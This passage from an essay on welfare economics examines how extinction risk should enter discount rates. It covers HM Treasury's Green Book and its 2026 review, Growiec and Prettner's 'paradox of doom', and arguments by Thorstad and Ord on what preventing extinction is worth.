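| 0.5% | 39% | 200 years |
| 1% | 63% | 100 years |
| 2% | 87% | 50 years |
| 5% | 99.4% | 20 years |

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, report that models of whole economies typically use a discount rate of around 5 per cent a year. If that rate reflected only the risk of extinction, humanity would last about another 20 years on average, and it's hard to believe that the economists who use such rates expect that. Someone who discounts welfare at 2 per cent but puts the risk of extinction at 0.1 per cent needs another reason for the remaining 1.9 percentage points, such as pure time preference.

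Even 0.1 per cent a year may be too high, as Stern's team acknowledged. Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years, and at that risk its chance of lasting so long would have been about 1 in 10¹³⁰. But our survival is evidence only about old dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes. Nuclear weapons or engineered diseases could be more likely to kill everyone.

### The British government's discount rate

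The current edition of HM Treasury's *The Green Book*, the British government's guide to judging its own projects, dates from February 2026. The guidance that accompanied it, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), listed pure time preference and catastrophic risk separately:

3.5% = 0.5% + 1.0% + (1.0 × 2.0%)

The 0.5 per cent is pure time preference and the 1.0 per cent is catastrophic risk, which HM Treasury calls L. The term in brackets allows for growth. It is ηg in Ramsey's formula, with η = 1 and growth, g, of 2 per cent a year.

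HM Treasury left out growth when it discounted effects on health, which gave a rate of 1.5 per cent. At that rate, a year of healthy life 30 years from now counted for 0.64 of a year today. If catastrophic risk had been the only reason to discount, that future year would have counted for 0.74.

For projects lasting more than 50 years, officials also had to repeat their calculations without pure time preference. HM Treasury had accepted Stern's conclusion that it is wrong to use this preference to justify large, irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present. A benefit of £1 million in 50 years was worth £197,000 with pure time preference and £248,000 without it.

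L covered natural disasters as well as extinction, and it included a small premium because public projects tend to bring the largest benefits when people are already well off. If L had represented only extinction, 1 per cent would have implied a 63 per cent chance of it within a century. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report to HM Treasury, describes L as a mixture of existential risk, mortality and obsolescence, "each in unspecified quantities", so no one can tell from L what chance of extinction the government was assuming.

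Freeman and Groom recommended keeping L at 1 per cent but using it only as a premium for benefits that rise and fall with the economy. They would leave individual mortality out of the rate and have officials allow for obsolescence when estimating a project's benefits. Officials could also allow for extinction in those estimates, as long as they don't discount for it too.

Freeman and Groom also recommended subtracting half a percentage point from the rate to allow for rare economic disasters. The UK government had drawn the opposite conclusion about danger in a policy paper written while the rate was still 3.5 per cent. It said that a high L means society should consume more in the near term.

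A 1 per cent chance of extinction next year lowers the expected value of an extra pound next year by 1 per cent, which is a reason to save less. A possible disaster with survivors is instead a reason to save more. If there is a 1 per cent chance that everyone's income will halve, for example, the expected value of an extra pound rises by 1.4 per cent, because on Freeman and Groom's figures the pound would do about 2.4 times as much good after the fall in income.

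The size of pure time preference remains in dispute. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, urged HM Treasury to set it to zero, arguing that favouring present generations is hard to justify morally. Freeman and Groom kept it at 0.5 per cent, but admitted that good evidence about society's preferences is scarce. They wanted officials to replace the second calculation with a timeline of a project's undiscounted benefits, so that people could discuss fairness separately.

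HM Treasury updated its discounting guidance on 28 October 2026. The notice of the update didn't describe the changes, according to EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026). The University of York (2026) reports that the government has lowered the main rate to 3 per cent, and that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. Freeman and Groom had proposed the same rate, with 2 per cent for delay and 1 per cent for risk. But the total alone doesn't show how much of the new rate, if any, accounts for the chance of extinction.

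### Whose stopping counts

Fenichel and colleagues used individuals' death rates to calculate discount rates for governments, but Freeman and Groom want to leave those death rates out. Growiec and Prettner's model shows why the two approaches differ.

In the model, humanity has a constant chance M of dying out in each period. If it survives, each person still has a constant chance m of dying, whatever their age. A selfish person will enjoy the next period only if both dangers pass, so their discount factor is

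(1−m)(1−M).

With m = 1 per cent and M = 0.1 per cent a year, this is 0.989. The person doesn't care whether they die alone or with everyone else.

Someone else might care about their whole dynasty and give each member's welfare equal weight. In each period, deaths multiply the dynasty's size by 1−m and births multiply it by 1+b. If births exactly replace deaths, then (1+b)(1−m) = 1, so the individual death rate cancels out and the discount factor is 1−M, or 0.999. A benefit a century away then has a weight of 0.90, compared with 0.33 for the selfish person.

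The result assumes that the dynasty is too large to die out by bad luck. It also assumes that a newborn's welfare fully makes up for the welfare that a dead member would have had. Growiec and Prettner relax the second assumption by taking the perspective of a gene. A child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so one birth doesn't fully replace one death. The discount factor becomes

(1−M)(1−m)^(1−α)

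where α is between 0 and 1, and is higher when births preserve more of the genome. With α = 0.5 and the same risks as before, the factor is 0.994.

People who agree about every risk can still disagree about γ because they care about different beings. A government should discount for its present citizens' deaths if it cares only about them, but not if it cares equally about the citizens who replace them. Someone who also cares about animals has less reason to discount even for human extinction, since many animals might survive it.

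The discount also depends on not knowing when extinction will happen. If everyone knew the date, extinction would add nothing to the discount before then, and welfare after it would have a weight of zero. The rations on Jevons's ship would work the same way if the crew knew exactly how long the voyage would last.

### Total and average welfare

If the population isn't stable, the discount factor also depends on how one combines the welfare of different people. Adding up everyone's welfare gives a discount factor of (1−M)(1+n), where n is the population's growth rate per period, because periods with more people get more weight. Averaging welfare within each period and then adding up the periods gives a factor of 1−M, however the population changes.

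| Yearly extinction risk and population growth | Total welfare | Average welfare in each period |
|---|---|---|
| M = 2%, n = 1% | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| M = 2%, n = −1% | 0.970 | 0.980 |
| M = 0.1%, n = 1% | 1.009 | 0.999 |

In the last row, the factor for total welfare is above 1. Each person's welfare still counts for less the later they live, but the population grows faster than the chance of humanity surviving falls. If this growth continued forever, the expected total would be infinite. Growiec and Prettner note that other reasons for discounting would probably prevent this. But for someone who rejects pure time preference, adding it to keep the total finite would only be a computing device.

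If the average is taken over everyone who ever lives, instead of separately for each period, and all lives are equally good, extinction next year would leave the average unchanged. The only loss would be from the lives it cut short. Growiec and Prettner's method does count the loss of future periods, because each period's average adds to the sum.

### Whether acknowledging the risk weakens prevention

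Growiec and Prettner argue that people who come to think extinction is more likely will become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. They think this may help explain why governments spend too little on preventing pandemics, climate change and disasters caused by artificial intelligence.

Their model contains no decision about prevention, since M is fixed. To test the claim, suppose each year of human existence is worth 1, so that the future beyond the next year is worth 1/M on average if humanity reaches it. A measure that lowers the chance of extinction by d for one year only then gains d/M years on average. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth one year when M is 0.1 per cent, but only 0.05 years when M is 2 per cent, because humanity then faces a higher risk of extinction in every later year.

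So the claim is correct for a cut of a fixed size. But when the risk is greater, a larger cut may also be possible. A cut of 0.1 percentage points removes all of the year's risk at M = 0.1 per cent, but only a twentieth of it at M = 2 per cent. If a measure removes a fraction f of the risk, the cut is d = fM and the gain is f years, whatever M is.

Permanent cuts have larger effects. The average future grows from 1/M years to 1/(M−d), which gives the following gains:

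| Measure | Years gained at M = 0.1% | Years gained at M = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the risk by 0.05 points for one year | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Halve the risk for one year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cut the risk by 0.05 points permanently | 1,000 | 1.3 |
| Halve the risk permanently | 1,000 | 50 |

Permanently halving the risk of extinction doubles the average length of the future, which is a bigger gain if that future was already long. A higher M therefore weakens the case for some kinds of prevention and leaves the case for others unchanged.

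However, Growiec and Prettner also think that governments currently act as though M were about zero. Someone who believes M is zero sees no risk to remove, and so no benefit in any measure against extinction. Convincing them that the risk is real can only strengthen the case for such measures. The paradox could arise only if they accepted some risk and then raised their estimate.

Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for cases in which people believe a particular measure, such as pausing the development of dangerous AI, would lower the risk. But people normally support measures against extinction because they expect them to lower the risk, so the exception covers most of the cases the claim is about.

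Their argument is stronger for prevention that takes a long time to work. If a measure removes a fraction f of the risk in a single year, T years from now, it gains f(1−M)ᵀ years, because humanity has to last until then to benefit. Halving the risk 50 years from now gains 0.48 years at M = 0.1 per cent and 0.18 at M = 2 per cent. People who believe the risk is high therefore have a reason to prefer protection that works soon, and to spend less on projects that will be useful only in the next century, such as a sea wall.

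### Thorstad's argument and a falling risk

The philosopher David Thorstad made a related argument in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) against people who believe both that the risk of extinction is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. In his simplest model, every century is equally good and equally dangerous. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth f centuries, so removing all of it gains only one century on average. One more century for all of humanity is a great deal, but far less than the millions of years people often have in mind.

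Making later centuries better changes this less than one might expect. Suppose the second century is twice as good as the first, the third is three times as good, and so on. If the risk per century is r, removing all of this century's risk is then worth 1/r times the value of the first century, or five times that value when r is 20 per cent.

The usual reply is that the danger may be temporary. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at one in six, counting permanent collapse as well as extinction. He thinks that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period because its power to destroy itself has grown faster than its wisdom, and that a civilisation that survives this period could become much safer.

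Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 2 per cent for a century and 0.01 per cent after that. Cutting the first year's risk by 0.1 percentage points then adds 1.4 years to humanity's expected survival. The same cut adds 0.05 years if the risk stays at 2 per cent forever, and about 135 years if the later risk is one in a million per year.

If the danger will pass, a high risk today can strengthen the case for prevention. With the later risk still at 0.01 per cent a year, halving the first year's risk gains 14 expected years if the risk during the dangerous century is 2 per cent a year, but only 4.6 if it is 0.1 per cent. Humanity is less likely to reach the safe period at the higher risk, but the reduction in the first year's risk is 20 times as large.

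Thorstad accepts that a sharp fall in risk would make prevention very valuable again, but doubts that there is good evidence for one. New technology could bring new dangers, and existing weapons could become cheaper and easier to make. However, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that richer societies will spend a larger share of their income on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them than staying alive. That spending may eventually lower the risk, but only if it is effective enough.

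Defenders of prevention don't have to be confident that the risk will fall. Suppose someone gives a 90 per cent chance to a constant risk of 2 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance to the pattern in which the risk falls to one in a million. Cutting this year's risk by 0.1 points then gains 13.6 years on average, nearly all of it from the optimistic case. So the reply defeats the claim that a high present risk makes prevention unimportant. But it makes the value of prevention depend on a forecast about the distant future that nobody can check, as with the agent that gave a one in a million chance to never stopping.

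### Whether extinction risk makes the discount rate positive

If there is any chance of extinction this year, a person's welfare next year should count for slightly less than the same welfare today. Some people conclude that society needs a positive discount rate forever, even without pure time preference. A constant rate of this kind would give the distant future almost no weight, just as a constant pure time preference does.

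This conclusion requires more than a risk above zero in every year. In *The Precipice*, Ord objects to using today's risk as a permanent discount rate, because the risk can change. The weight of the distant future depends on whether all the later risks add up to a finite number. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent this century and halves in each century after that. The chance of surviving to any given date then never falls below about 81 per cent. The discount rate is always positive but approaches zero, and the distant future keeps most of its weight.

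If the risk falls more slowly, the weight does approach zero. For example, if the risk is 10 per cent in the first century, 5 per cent in the second, 3.3 per cent in the third and so on, the sum of the risks grows without limit. Humanity would still have about a 47 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 centuries, compared with less than 1 in 10⁴⁵ if the risk stayed at 10 per cent per century.

Physical limits probably prevent any civilisation from lasting forever, so the practical disagreement is about how quickly and how far the risk falls. Population growth can also make the discount rate for total welfare negative, as in the third row of the table with M = 0.1 per cent, even though extinction is always possible.

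### Comparisons that don't depend on future risk

Some choices don't require a forecast of extinction risk at all. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024), Ord shows that certain ways of improving the long-term future compare in the same way whatever discounting one applies to it. Let wₜ be the chance that humanity lasts until year t, and uₜ the welfare in that year if it does. Everything after the present year is then worth

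F = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + …

Suppose one project raises the chance of surviving this year by 1 per cent of its original value, from 98 per cent to 98.98 per cent. Every later w also rises by 1 per cent, so the project is worth 0.01F. A second project that makes life 1 per cent better in every later year is also worth 0.01F. The two are equally good whether the later risk is constant, falling or rising, as long as F is finite and neither project affects that risk.

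The same reasoning works for projects that aren't equally good. If one project brings at least as much benefit as another in every year that humanity survives, it is at least as valuable, however the risk of extinction varies over time. If it brings twice as much in every year, it is twice as valuable.

Comparisons between benefits that arrive at different times still depend on the risk. Suppose a policy can bring a benefit of 1 a year for ten years, or 0.1 a year for as long as humanity exists. With M = 0.1 per cent, the temporary benefit is worth about 10 and the lasting one 100. With M = 2 per cent, they are worth about 9.1 and 5, so the temporary benefit is worth more.

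Ord's result also limits what follows from Growiec and Prettner's paradox. Someone who becomes more pessimistic about the risk in later centuries should place less value on both preventing extinction this year and improving all later life. But both values fall in the same proportion, so they have no reason to move money from one to the other. They do have a reason to spend more on people alive today, because the costs of both projects are paid now and are not discounted.
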